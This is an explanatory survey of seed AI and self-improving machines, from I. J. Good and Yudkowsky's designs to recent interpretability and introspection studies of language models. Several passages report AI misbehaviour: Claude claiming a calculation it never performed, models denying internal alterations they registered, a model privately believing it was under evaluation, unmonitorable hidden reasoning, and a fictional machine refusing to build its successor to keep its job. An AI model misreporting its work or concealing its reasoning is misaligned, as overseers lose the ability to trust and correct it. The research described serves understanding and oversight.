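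If each component cost ten dollars, like an artificial neuron, the careful machine would cost $10 billion and the careless one $100 trillion. Ingenuity would therefore save a great deal of money, but even the careful machine would far exceed the budget Good thought realistic. To build it for a millikeynes, engineers would have to cut the price of a component to 28 cents.

A random network can have a very short description, consisting of the number of neurons, the statistical pattern of their connections and the learning rule. People might therefore have had to write only a short design for Good's machine, even if its hardware was vast. He did not estimate the length of the design, but he expected it to be hard to find. The designers would have to guess which features of the brain mattered for intelligence and which were merely biochemical. They would also have to set many numerical values,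 and he thought that without better theory the experiments needed "might be prohibitive". In his view, the machine would not reach the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small".

### When the machine begins to improve itself

In the 1965 paper, people design, fund and teach the first ultraintelligent machine before it starts to design better ones. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use, so his neural network is a proposal only for the first machine.

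Good considered one obstacle to this plan, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Turing had used the phrase "out of all recognition" in 1947 for a program whose instructions change as it learns. Good's machine changes by adding hardware, and he did not describe it reading or rewriting its own design.

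Before that point, he expected progress to come from people and computers working closely together, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person imagination. He thought the achievements of these partnerships might persuade donors to give large grants by about 1980. This is also a feedback process, but it runs through human researchers and their sponsors. Good also expected the builders, rather than the machine itself, to take the step from human-level to ultraintelligent ability, by doubling the budget.

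Good's IBM lecture comes closer to a seed AI. He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making such changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II. A machine that also improves this method shows type II learning, and the series can continue to higher types. A chess program that adjusts the value of a knight after each game would reach type II only if it also found a better rule for making the adjustments. Good conjectured that successive layers of the cortex correspond to some extent to higher and higher types.

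Good added that a machine might reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, and so improve without feedback from a teacher. The machine would need a test for which classifications were better. He suggested favouring simple hypotheses, but he knew of no adequate general measure of simplicity.

These passages describe a machine that improves its own ability to improve itself, without requiring that it first be more intelligent than a person. But Good did not work out a mechanism for this, and his 1965 design does not allow for it. The network's connections change while the rule for changing them stays fixed, so it learns only in the ordinary sense.

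Good therefore anticipated seed AI mainly by claiming that gains would compound. He did not expect the first machine to be cheap or to be built by a handful of people, and he gave it no way to inspect its own workings. He also did not explain how it could be sure that a successor would keep its purposes. In 1958 he said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and in 1965 he hoped that the first one would be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

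## The architecture of Yudkowsky's seed AI, 1998 to 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky put self-inspection, which Good's machine lacked, at the centre of the seed AI he designed between 1998 and 2002. His first design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, grew out of an exchange with the philosopher Max More, who had challenged the claim that an AI with human ability would lead to one with superhuman ability. Yudkowsky tried to list every principle that would affect such an AI's development, and realised that the list needed its own page. He posted the document in September 1998, when it was about half finished and 210 kilobytes long. When he announced a second version in May 2000, he wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".

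Yudkowsky's general plan stayed the same over these years, though the details changed a lot. People would build a crude general mind, teach it, and help it understand its own design until it could take over the design work.

### Aicore and its domdules

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) laid out a series of programs leading up to the seed AI, which he named Elisson. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. He set 2010 as the target date but would have preferred 2005.

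The early programs would share an architecture called Aicore, made up of "domdules", or domain modules. Each domdule would enable the program to reason about one domain, such as chess, stock prices or source code. It would have four jobs, which Yudkowsky called representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a domdule for analysing cash flow. It would represent the domain with data structures such as payments, dates and balances. It would notice things by running many small routines, called codelets, that annotate these data with simple facts. One codelet might mark a customer's payment as late, and another might link it to an overdraft two days later. Other codelets would offer simple actions, such as moving a payment to a different date. The program would understand these facts by connecting them to causes and goals, treating the late payment as the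 cause of the overdraft and the overdraft as something to avoid. It would invent by starting from a goal, such as never running out of cash, and designing a payment schedule that meets it.

A programmer would write only the part about cash flow. "Architectural" domdules, which handle matters common to every domain, such as causes, goals and similarities, would supply the general reasoning. Yudkowsky also expected skills to carry over, so that a program that could already look for anomalies would find them in cash flow after a little practice. One of the main unknowns in the plan was how much ability people could get by combining domdules and how much extra work that would take.

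### From hand-written modules to Elisson

Yudkowsky worked out the sequence backwards, starting from the finished seed AI. The first program, Aicore One or "Chrystalyn", leaves out nearly everything that makes a seed AI difficult. It cannot alter its architecture or learn a new domain by itself. Programmers write each codelet by hand and attach standard labels so that the rest of the system can identify what it does. Two domdules might work together only if whoever wrote one knew about the other. Chrystalyn would improve itself to some extent, at least as much as Lenat's Eurisko, which Yudkowsky admired. Yudkowsky compared Chrystalyn to a picture of a mind, which later versions would turn into a sculpture and then a mind.

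With Aicore Two, copies of the program around the world would exchange useful rules and routines through a shared pool. Yudkowsky worried that they might collect all the easy gains in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen.

In Aicore Three, the domdules would link themselves. People might still have to label the functions, but the program would learn how two sets of labels correspond by studying similarities and quantities that vary together. If one domdule labels the due dates of bills and another labels the start times of shifts, the program might discover that both are points in time and apply its scheduling skills to both. Programmers would document the code in a form the AI could understand, and the AI might replace much of that code with its own. Yudkowsky thought this stage "necessary, but not sufficient". He expected it to produce a superbly optimised program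 with some new tricks, but not a wholly new design.

Elisson would be the seed AI itself. Its builders would explain to it the low-level code, the architecture and the reasoning behind the architecture. The reasoning matters because code records a decision but not the reason for it. Suppose the designers limit a memory to 10,000 items because searching a larger one would take too long. If Elisson knows this reason as well as the number in the code, it can work out that a faster search method makes the limit unnecessary.

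Yudkowsky wrote that it is "only a short step up to self-invention" from full self-understanding. He argued that if a massive search through all possible designs could produce an innovation in theory, a self-modifying mind that understands search should be able to produce it in practice. This does not follow, because a better design can exist without any feasible search reaching it. Even a program of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible versions. Understanding the reasons behind a design would narrow the search, but Yudkowsky did not show by how much. His plan also called for the builders to add a "spark of creativity" at this point, but he did not explain how.

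### Five levels of organization

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky gave a more detailed account of the mind itself. He divided it into five levels, each of which rests on the one below:

1. Code: the instructions and data structures that programmers handle directly. The human equivalent is neurons.
2. Sensory modalities: built-in systems, such as vision, that extract features from raw input and can also produce mental images.
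3. Concepts: patterns that the mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse.
4. Thoughts: structures of concepts, each assembled for one occasion, that change a mental image.
5. Deliberation: sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design.

Yudkowsky summarized the middle three levels: "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented." He gave modalities much of the representing and noticing that he had earlier assigned to domdules, and gave the understanding and inventing to the higher levels.

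Yudkowsky believed that the most damaging mistake in AI had been to program a high-level process without the levels underneath it. As an analogy, he imagined researchers who do not know how a processor adds two 32-bit numbers and who try to store every sum as a separate fact. They would need

2³² × 2³² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries,

whereas a small circuit that works on the individual bits can do any of these sums. He thought that AI's trouble with common sense often had a similar origin. Researchers were storing statements such as "if X passes Y on the way to B, X is closer to B", although a mind with visual imagery could picture the road and look. He conceded that the analogy was somewhat unfair and did not prove his diagnosis.

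To illustrate the levels, Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, and he reconstructed what must have happened in the second or less it took to form that image.

The phrase "triangular light bulb" calls up two concepts. Each has what Yudkowsky called a kernel, a pattern that works in two directions. The modality's feature detectors can use the "triangular" kernel to check whether an image is triangular, and its feature controllers can use the same kernel to make an image triangular. The thought is a structure that applies "triangular" to "light bulb", not the reverse. When the modality carries out the thought, a conflict appears because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid. A neighbouring concept, the pyramid, resolves it. The light bulb concept also includes the knowledge that bulbs are glass, which causes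 a second conflict because sharp glass cuts. Rounding the edges resolves this, and the image becomes stable.

Deliberation would come next. If the program were designing a lamp for a ship, the flat sides might prompt the thought that this bulb would not roll off a table. Yudkowsky described an open question as a magnet for thoughts, so an open question about rolling would make this thought more likely. At the bottom level, the computer would run general routines for features, kernels and conflicts, without any code that programmers had written specifically for light bulbs.

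Much of this reconstruction is guesswork, as Yudkowsky admitted. He could not observe how his mind chose the pyramid, and he meant the exercise to introduce his theory, with the evidence to come from elsewhere. A designer would need kernels that can recognise things, alter images and combine with one another, and that a computer can learn from experience in a reasonable time. He called meeting all these requirements at once the fundamental challenge, and worked out only simple cases. For example, "red" might be a cluster of points in a space of colours. The program recognises red things by how close their colours are to the centre of the cluster, and it imagines a thing as red by setting its colour to that centre.

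### Concepts that the program can take apart

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to form its own concepts even where a programmer could easily supply them. His main example was the number five. A programmer could write a counter that labels any group of up to about four billion objects, but it would count only the kinds of things the programmer had thought of. It might count five billiard balls but fail to count five groups of balls or five of the AI's own thoughts.

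In his alternative, the program remembers a group of five things and pairs its members one to one with those of a new group. If neither group has anything left over, the new group has five members. Small changes to this procedure produce other useful concepts. Allowing leftovers in the new group makes it a test for "five or more", and allowing them in the remembered group makes it a test for "five or fewer". (The paper swaps these two.) Random changes to ordinary code usually break it, so a program meant to improve its own contents needs contents with parts it can rearrange.

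The AI would learn such concepts from a series of small tasks in a simulated world, perhaps one of billiard balls or a Go board of 100 by 100 points. In one version, it faces a row of "gates" and must choose the correct option out of four at each. To pass the test for "five", it has to pick the group of five balls at ten consecutive gates, which would happen by chance about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

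Even so, the AI might learn the wrong concept. If it takes a roughly fixed time to process each ball, it can pass by forming the concept of "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Yudkowsky pointed out that psychologists had made a similar mistake when they thought infants were responding to the number of objects in a display. The infants were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines.

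### The goal system

For the AI's goals, Yudkowsky adopted the standard formula from decision theory. The desirability of an action A is

D(A) = V(A) + p₁V(E₁) + p₂V(E₂) + …,

where V is the value that something has for its own sake, the E's are the events to which the action is likely to lead, and the p's are their probabilities. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of a result worth 10 but also a 10% chance of a side effect worth −30. Its desirability is 8 − 3 = 5. A plan with only a 60% chance of the same result and no side effects scores 6, so the AI should choose that one.

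The program uses subgoals as shortcuts because following every chain of consequences to its end would take too long. If its goal is a bicycle, and making wheels usually leads to a bicycle, then making wheels inherits desirability from that goal. The subgoal is desirable only where it is predicted to lead to a bicycle, so making a wheel that does not fit the frame is not desirable.

Planning also requires knowing what causes what, while prediction can rely on correlations alone. A rooster's crow is a good sign that the sun will rise soon, but making the rooster crow does not make the sun rise.

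Yudkowsky contrasted this arrangement with human motivation. Evolution gave people separate drives that persist even when they no longer serve reproduction, as the use of contraception shows. In his AI, a subgoal should lose its force as soon as the program learns that it no longer leads to anything of value. The system's behaviour therefore depends on the quality of its predictions and on the top-level goals its builders gave it. The 2002 paper leaves aside the choice of those goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* deals at length with the design of a goal system that would make an AI benevolent.

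### The first milestones

In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the order in which he expected the parts of the seed AI to start working. He posted it in August 2001 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, as a supplement to his design document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. At the first milestone, the parts work in isolation. At the second, they all work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The builders choose the thought beforehand, prepare every concept it needs, and debug the system while it runs. They may not write special code for that thought, so the machinery has to be general.

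After that, the work divides into three tracks, for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The builders first write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they delete it, put the AI in a simulated world where the concept would be obvious and useful, and see whether the AI forms it again. Yudkowsky expected that getting the AI to discover the general concept of number on its own would be extremely difficult. Thoughts start as fixed templates with blanks for the program to fill and eventually become as flexible as grammatical sentences. In deliberation, one thought first has to trigger another as planned, and later the AI has to produce real sequences of thoughts that nobody planned.

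Yudkowsky guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it produced real sequences of thoughts from templates and hand-written number concepts. His less optimistic guess was that it would first need to be able to form the concept of three balls by itself.

These milestones belong to the first of three stages, in which the program modifies itself only in unintelligent ways, much as Eurisko did. In the second stage, it applies its general intelligence to its own design and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, people mostly teach it and supply hardware, until its skill at design passes the human level. Yudkowsky used "hard takeoff" to mean self-improvement that continues without significant human help until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. He thought this would probably begin in the third stage, while the AI was still some way below human ability, but advised builders to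 assume for safety that it could begin earlier. He wrote that he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff, but not which of them were necessary.

### How small the core would be

The LessWrong entry *Seed AI* describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence, but such a program need not be short. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple". At the stage where his AI could perhaps learn tic-tac-toe, it would already have working modalities, concepts, mental imagery and a system for producing thoughts. He thought the right subsystems, each in a crude form, might work together as a "complete but imbecilic mind".

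Yudkowsky rejected the idea that intelligence has a single essence. "Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI," he wrote, and he blamed much of the field's record on "physics envy", the hope that one principle would explain everything, like a good equation in physics. The human cortex has 52 distinct areas in each hemisphere, and he expected an AI to have roughly the same order of complexity as the human system, though with less mess.

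People would have to write only part of that complexity. According to the 2002 paper, the complexity of the modalities is bounded, while that of concepts and thoughts is open-ended. The core would therefore be small compared with the mind that grew from it, but still very large for a computer program. Yudkowsky suspected that programming might not be most of the work, because people would also have to devise the long series of tasks from which the AI learned. Turing also expected education to be a major part of the job, but he hoped for a child machine with little built-in mechanism, whereas Yudkowsky considered blank-slate thinking one of the field's worst habits.

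Yudkowsky's case for a complicated core relies heavily on the fact that evolution produced a brain with many specialised parts. Because evolution cannot plan ahead and builds on whatever already exists, the brain may be more complicated than intelligence requires. He accepted this but warned that simplifying the design might leave out something important.

Foundation models have since weakened Yudkowsky's case considerably. Fairly uniform networks, trained by comparatively short programs on a lot of data, have learned concepts and can reason in many steps, although nobody designed a separate subsystem for either. In 2002 he had classed neural networks among the stand-alone tools that might help in an AI's early stages but could not replace a full system of parts. He was right that a program has to learn its concepts from experience, but he overestimated how much structure people would have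 to build in first.

### Advantages over an evolved mind

The last part of the 2002 paper describes advantages an AI could have over evolved minds, especially in improving itself. One is access to its own lower levels. People can remember a birthday party but not how the brain stored it, and their beliefs about how vision works do not change how they see. An AI might be able to inspect such processes, and its beliefs might have more influence on them. Yudkowsky also hoped for a sensory modality for code, which he called a "codic cortex", but did not expect one in the early stages.

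Evolution built nearly all of the human brain before general intelligence appeared, and the older parts have not had time to adapt to it. A seed AI, by contrast, would have a primitive form of general intelligence almost from the beginning and could use it to help build everything else. Its designers could also change several parts at once, whereas in evolution every step has to be useful when it occurs.

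Computer hardware is faster than the brain but less parallel. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a person who answers within a second has used fewer than 200 steps in sequence. A 2 GHz processor runs ten million times as many cycles in that second, but it cannot match the brain's 10¹⁴ connections, which all work in parallel. Yudkowsky therefore suggested redesigning some mental processes to exploit speed. The brain may find a relevant memory by comparing the present scene with every stored memory at once. A computer could instead calculate a rough code for each memory so that similar memories are stored in the same place, though it would miss some associations that a person would find obvious.

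Computers can also make exact copies and keep a full record of what a program did, which should help a program that studies itself. But human-written code usually crashes after a small random change, while a neural network generally gets only a little worse. Yudkowsky did not think better programming languages would remove this difference. This fragility is a serious handicap for a program meant to improve by rewriting its code, at least until it understands the code well enough to choose its changes.

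### What became of the designs

Neither Aicore nor Elisson ever became a working program. In June 1999 Yudkowsky was still designing Flare, a programming language for eventually writing the AI. He had more than half a megabyte of notes on it but no finished design. He called Chrystalyn "simply an idea" that would need about a month of thought before it became a design. The theory of 2002 was also untested. Yudkowsky explained how an AI might notice that it was going round in circles over the sentence "This sentence is false", but added that nobody would know whether it worked that way until somebody tried it.

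Yudkowsky soon gave up the route he had planned in 1999, and in a note he later added to the plan, he called much of it obsolete. The Singularity Institute now intended to have a private research team go directly to the seed AI, in three stages, instead of developing it as an open-source project or starting an AI industry first. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which meant that building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. That understanding came from the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* rather than from experience with a running system. He kept the older plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

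## Can a program understand its own code?

Elisson's builders were to explain its code to it, which would have helped only if Elisson could understand the explanation. Self-legibility requires a program to be able to obtain its own code, understand what the parts do and why they are there, and predict the effects of changing them.

A program can understand two parts of its code and still mispredict what will happen when it joins them. Suppose a chess program tries to save time by storing the score of every position it examines, so that it can look the score up if the position recurs. It understands both its scoring routine and how the store works. But it files positions only by where the pieces stand, and two positions that look identical on the board can differ in whether a player may still castle. The program will sometimes look up the wrong score and play a bad move.

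### Obtaining the code

An ordinary program can simply open the file that holds its code. It can also reproduce the code without a file, though at first this seems impossible. A program that prints a text has to contain the text, and the command to print it makes the program longer than what it prints. The solution is to use the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as a quotation:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

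Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole line again. In the programming language Python, the trick takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked %r. The second fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is the same two lines.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a far more general result in 1938, now called the recursion theorem. Suppose a program takes any code c and data x and outputs f(c, x). Kleene showed that some program, with code e, outputs f(e, x) when given any x. So whatever a program can do with another program's code, some program can do with its own. For example, if programmers can write a program that translates any code or searches it for errors, they can also write one that translates or searches itself.

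The theorem guarantees only that a program can access its own text. It applies equally to a program that counts the commas in its code and one that redesigns itself. A neural network's weights can also be accessed without much difficulty. Seven billion weights at two bytes each fill a 14-gigabyte file, which any program with access to the disk can read.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Understanding code is much harder, and in general it is impossible. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

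Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. If a checker could read any program and always report correctly whether it can add any two whole numbers, someone could write a program that obtains its own code, runs the checker on it and does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports that the program adds correctly, the program prints 0 whatever the numbers are. If the checker reports that it doesn't, the program adds correctly. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The same argument works for any other behavior that some programs have and others lack.

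Rice's theorem, which people sometimes cite as proof that programs cannot understand programs, covers only what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. It does not cover the wording of the code or its running time. For example, a checker can tell whether some code exceeds 1,000 lines, or whether it finishes on a particular input within a million steps, by running it and counting the steps.

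The theorem also rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" is still possible, and compilers rely on checks of this kind. People can prove things about individual programs too. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used a proof of some 200,000 lines to show that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires.

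Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could follow a program until it stopped or began to repeat. This is little help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

A seed AI could discard any rewrite it was unable to evaluate and look for another, so it would not have to judge every possible program. Rice's theorem gives no estimate of how many valuable rewrites the AI would lose this way. Its designers could reduce the loss by writing the program in a form that is easy to analyse.

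### Flare, the codic cortex and the self-optimizing compiler

Flare was meant to be such a form. Yudkowsky observed that what makes a program coherent usually exists only in the programmer's mind, or at best in notes written for people. Flare would put some of this into the program by storing code in XML, a text format that wraps each item in named tags and lets anyone add more tags without disturbing the rest. In a chess program, a programmer might attach two tags to the number 4, one to record that it limits how far ahead the program searches and another to record that a deeper search would take too long. Yudkowsky called such a language "annotative" and argued that people think in much the same way, by noting arbitrary facts about things.

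He planned several versions. Flare Zero, a quick first release, would keep programs and their data in XML. Flare One would add the state of the running program and better support for code that examines itself. In Flare Two, the AI would become part of the language. Programmers would label each library routine with its purpose and likely consequences, so the AI could use the routine or detect when a person misused it.

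An AI would also need a way to take in code as a whole. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel, because people have a visual cortex but nothing similar for programs. A domdule for source code would serve as a "codic cortex". It would first reach the public as an intelligent debugger that helps programmers find mistakes.

*Sensory modality for code*, a later post on LessWrong, explores what such a sense would do. It starts with a simpler case, a vision system for a camera above a robot soccer match. The system finds unusual pixels, groups them into coloured shapes, groups the shapes into robots and a ball, converts their positions in the image to positions on the field, and tracks them between frames. It discards nearly all the detail, such as the robots' texture, and passes on only what the AI needs to think about. A sense for code might similarly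 replace a group of instructions with a black box labelled with its function, then combine groups of boxes into larger ones. If the labels were good enough, the AI could in principle rewrite the program from them alone.

The difficulty in the post's proposal is producing the labels. A program can easily shorten code, but it also has to separate what the code does from how it does it. Two sorting routines may have almost no lines in common and still deserve the same label. By Rice's theorem, no checker can determine in every case whether two pieces of code always give the same results, so a codic cortex would have to leave some boxes unlabelled or guess their labels.

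Yudkowsky expected the pieces to combine in a self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen. After a few years of work on Flare and Aicore, the AI would translate other languages into Flare and translate Flare into fast machine code. It would also turn machine code back into source code with names and comments. It could then inspect its own program in the computer's memory, and Yudkowsky concluded that it would be able to understand every part of its source code.

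This conclusion is too strong, because a compiler keeps a program's behaviour but discards its names and notes. In machine code, a limit of 10,000 stored items is just the number 10,000. The AI could work out what the number does, but unless the original notes survived, it would have to guess why someone chose it. However, Yudkowsky's hope for a program that reads programs has largely come true. Language models explain, translate and repair ordinary source code, and they learned to do so from large amounts of text and code, without Flare's notes or a purpose-built cortex.

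### Why a system might seek self-knowledge

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that designers might not have to build in an interest in self-knowledge. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) considers an AI that has goals and can alter its own software. A good change helps it for the rest of its existence. If a change takes ten days of work to find and makes the system 1% more productive, the extra output makes up for that work after 1,000 days, and the change remains useful after that. A bad change can also last and may leave the system unable to pursue its goals, so the system has a strong reason to learn how it works before it changes anything. Omohundro expected that a system without a good model of itself would try to make one, and that hiding its machine code would only give it another problem to solve.

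*The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) argued that repeated improvement would bring self-improving systems closer to the rational agent of economic theory, which has consistent preferences and chooses whatever it expects to satisfy them best. This would make the systems easier to predict in some respects, even for people who could not follow their code.

Omohundro's argument explains why a system would benefit from understanding itself, but not how it could. People have good reasons to want to know how their brains store memories, but learning even part of the answer took instruments and generations of research. The argument also assumes that the system weighs consequences far into the future, which many useful programs do not do.

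### Abilities that nobody wrote

Omohundro, like Yudkowsky in 1999, pictured a system whose important parts somebody had designed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), describe present-day AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the program that adjusts the weights, but they generally cannot say what a given weight contributes.

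This undermines the plan behind Flare. Elisson's builders could have told it why its memory was limited to 10,000 items, because one of them would have chosen that limit. But nobody chose the individual weights of a language model for a reason, so there are no reasons to record beside them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable" to its developers.

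Anthropic's researchers studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying patterns of activity inside the network and tracing how they affect one another. In one example, the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit. If the first path places the total between 88 and 97, and the second finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5.

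When asked how it had added two numbers to get 95, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of doing it during training. If Claude tried to improve its addition by working on the carrying step, it would be looking for a step that the researchers did not find.

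In a more troubling case, researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude sometimes said it had done the calculation, but the researchers saw no trace of one inside the network.

In some cases, the researchers in the study could also identify a part of Claude's computation, change it and get roughly the effect they expected. Claude had written a line of verse ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", and they found that it had chosen the word before it began the line. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". But these were temporary changes to a single line of verse, and people had found and made them. The method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and understanding the result for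 a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort.

### Asking a model to notice its own states

Later experiments tested whether models can observe their own internal activity directly. Most studied activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. Activations change with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next.

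A model may correctly describe itself as a neural network simply because it learned to say so in training. To distinguish such statements from real self-observation, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), required that a model's report depend on the internal state it describes, and that the model not first infer that state by reading its own output.

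To test for this, he put a known state into a model. For example, he recorded the model's activations as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly represented the concept of bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added such a pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded only if its answer was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the injected word.

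Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Lindsey also asked the model unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found that the injections did not make it more inclined to say yes.

The model often failed to detect weak injections, while injections that were too strong made the concept dominate its response and might produce garbled text. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Performance also depended on telling the model what to expect. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

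In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, the model said it had meant the word. The model apparently used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended, so altering them could mislead it about its own intentions.

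Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on large open-source models. The models could often detect an injection without being able to identify it, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A seed AI with this ability could detect a fault in itself but not locate it.

Some models seem to contain information about changes to their own computation that they don't report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight models whose weights are public, asking each whether somebody had altered its computation. The comparison cases included sham trials with no alteration, random disturbances of matching size, and an observer that saw only the model's text. None of the eight did better than chance, even though they contained the information needed to answer correctly. In *Latent Introspection*,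 a model also denied that anyone had injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded towards the end of the network. When the researchers gave the model accurate information about how introspection in AI works, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Low scores in such tests can therefore underestimate what a model can detect.

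Even a perfect score would not mean that a network understands what its weights do, as it would need to in order to rewrite itself. Noticing an injected thought about bread is like a person noticing a tune stuck in their head, which they can do without learning anything about the connections between their neurons.

### Training models to explain themselves

Models can learn to do much better on the injection test. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights on examples of injected concepts. Its accuracy on concepts that were not in the training examples rose from 0.4% to 85%. So the low rates in the earlier experiments do not reflect a fixed limit of neural networks.

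*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) set a task closer to reading a program. The researchers gave models patterns of activity from the network Llama-3.1-8B and trained the models to describe in words what each pattern responds to. The trained models could describe patterns they had not seen before, and a model described its own patterns better than other models did, an advantage the researchers call privileged access.

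*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that privileged access follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own internal numbers, while another model must first learn to translate them, so the advantage need not come from introspection in the psychological sense. The objection is reasonable but matters little for seed AI, because a program needs correct descriptions of its parts to improve itself, whether or not it gets them by introspection in that sense.

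A bigger problem is that the training needs correct answers to learn from. The descriptions for the Llama experiment came from Neuronpedia, a public database, so other tools had already described those patterns. If the skill carried over to parts of the network that nobody has described, a model could use it to explore itself. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tested something similar by training models to report signals such as the activity of individual neurons. The skill carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers that were absent from the training. For now, this kind of training teaches a model to read particular parts of itself but gives it no general ability to read the rest.

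*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which Goel and colleagues trained models to report how further training had altered their weights. This is closer to what a seed AI needs than spotting an injected word. But these models describe changes that have already happened, and a seed AI would have to know the effect of a change before making it.

### How far researchers have got

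To understand itself fully, a network would need something like a complete account of how it works, and the people best placed to produce one have turned to other goals. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, had long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

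Lindsey's reasons for urgency also bear on whether a model can understand itself. When a model writes out its reasoning, both people and the model can read it. But newer, more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them less legible in this respect. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

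In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that networks are easier to read than many researchers think. He attributes most of the apparent mess to flaws in older networks and weak tools. In his view, researchers were misled by a few early examples, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that these concepts have to be untangled before anything can be studied. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

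Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, the parts of a network are far easier to understand than most researchers believed. Predicting the effects of a change would still be difficult, because a network's behaviour depends on how millions of neurons act together. The chess program at the start of this section had only two parts to combine, and it had information about what each one did.

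### Improving a system without reading all of it

Opaque weights do not rule out self-improvement, because a modern AI system still has parts that a program can read. Its scaffold and the program that trains the model are both ordinary source code, which language models are good at reading and editing. The self-rewriting agents built since 2024 mostly change their scaffolds. A small edit to the training program can alter billions of weights, but no one can tell from reading the program what the new weights will do.

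A model might also get help from other models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe the original model's activations in writing, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations. Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being readable or true, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

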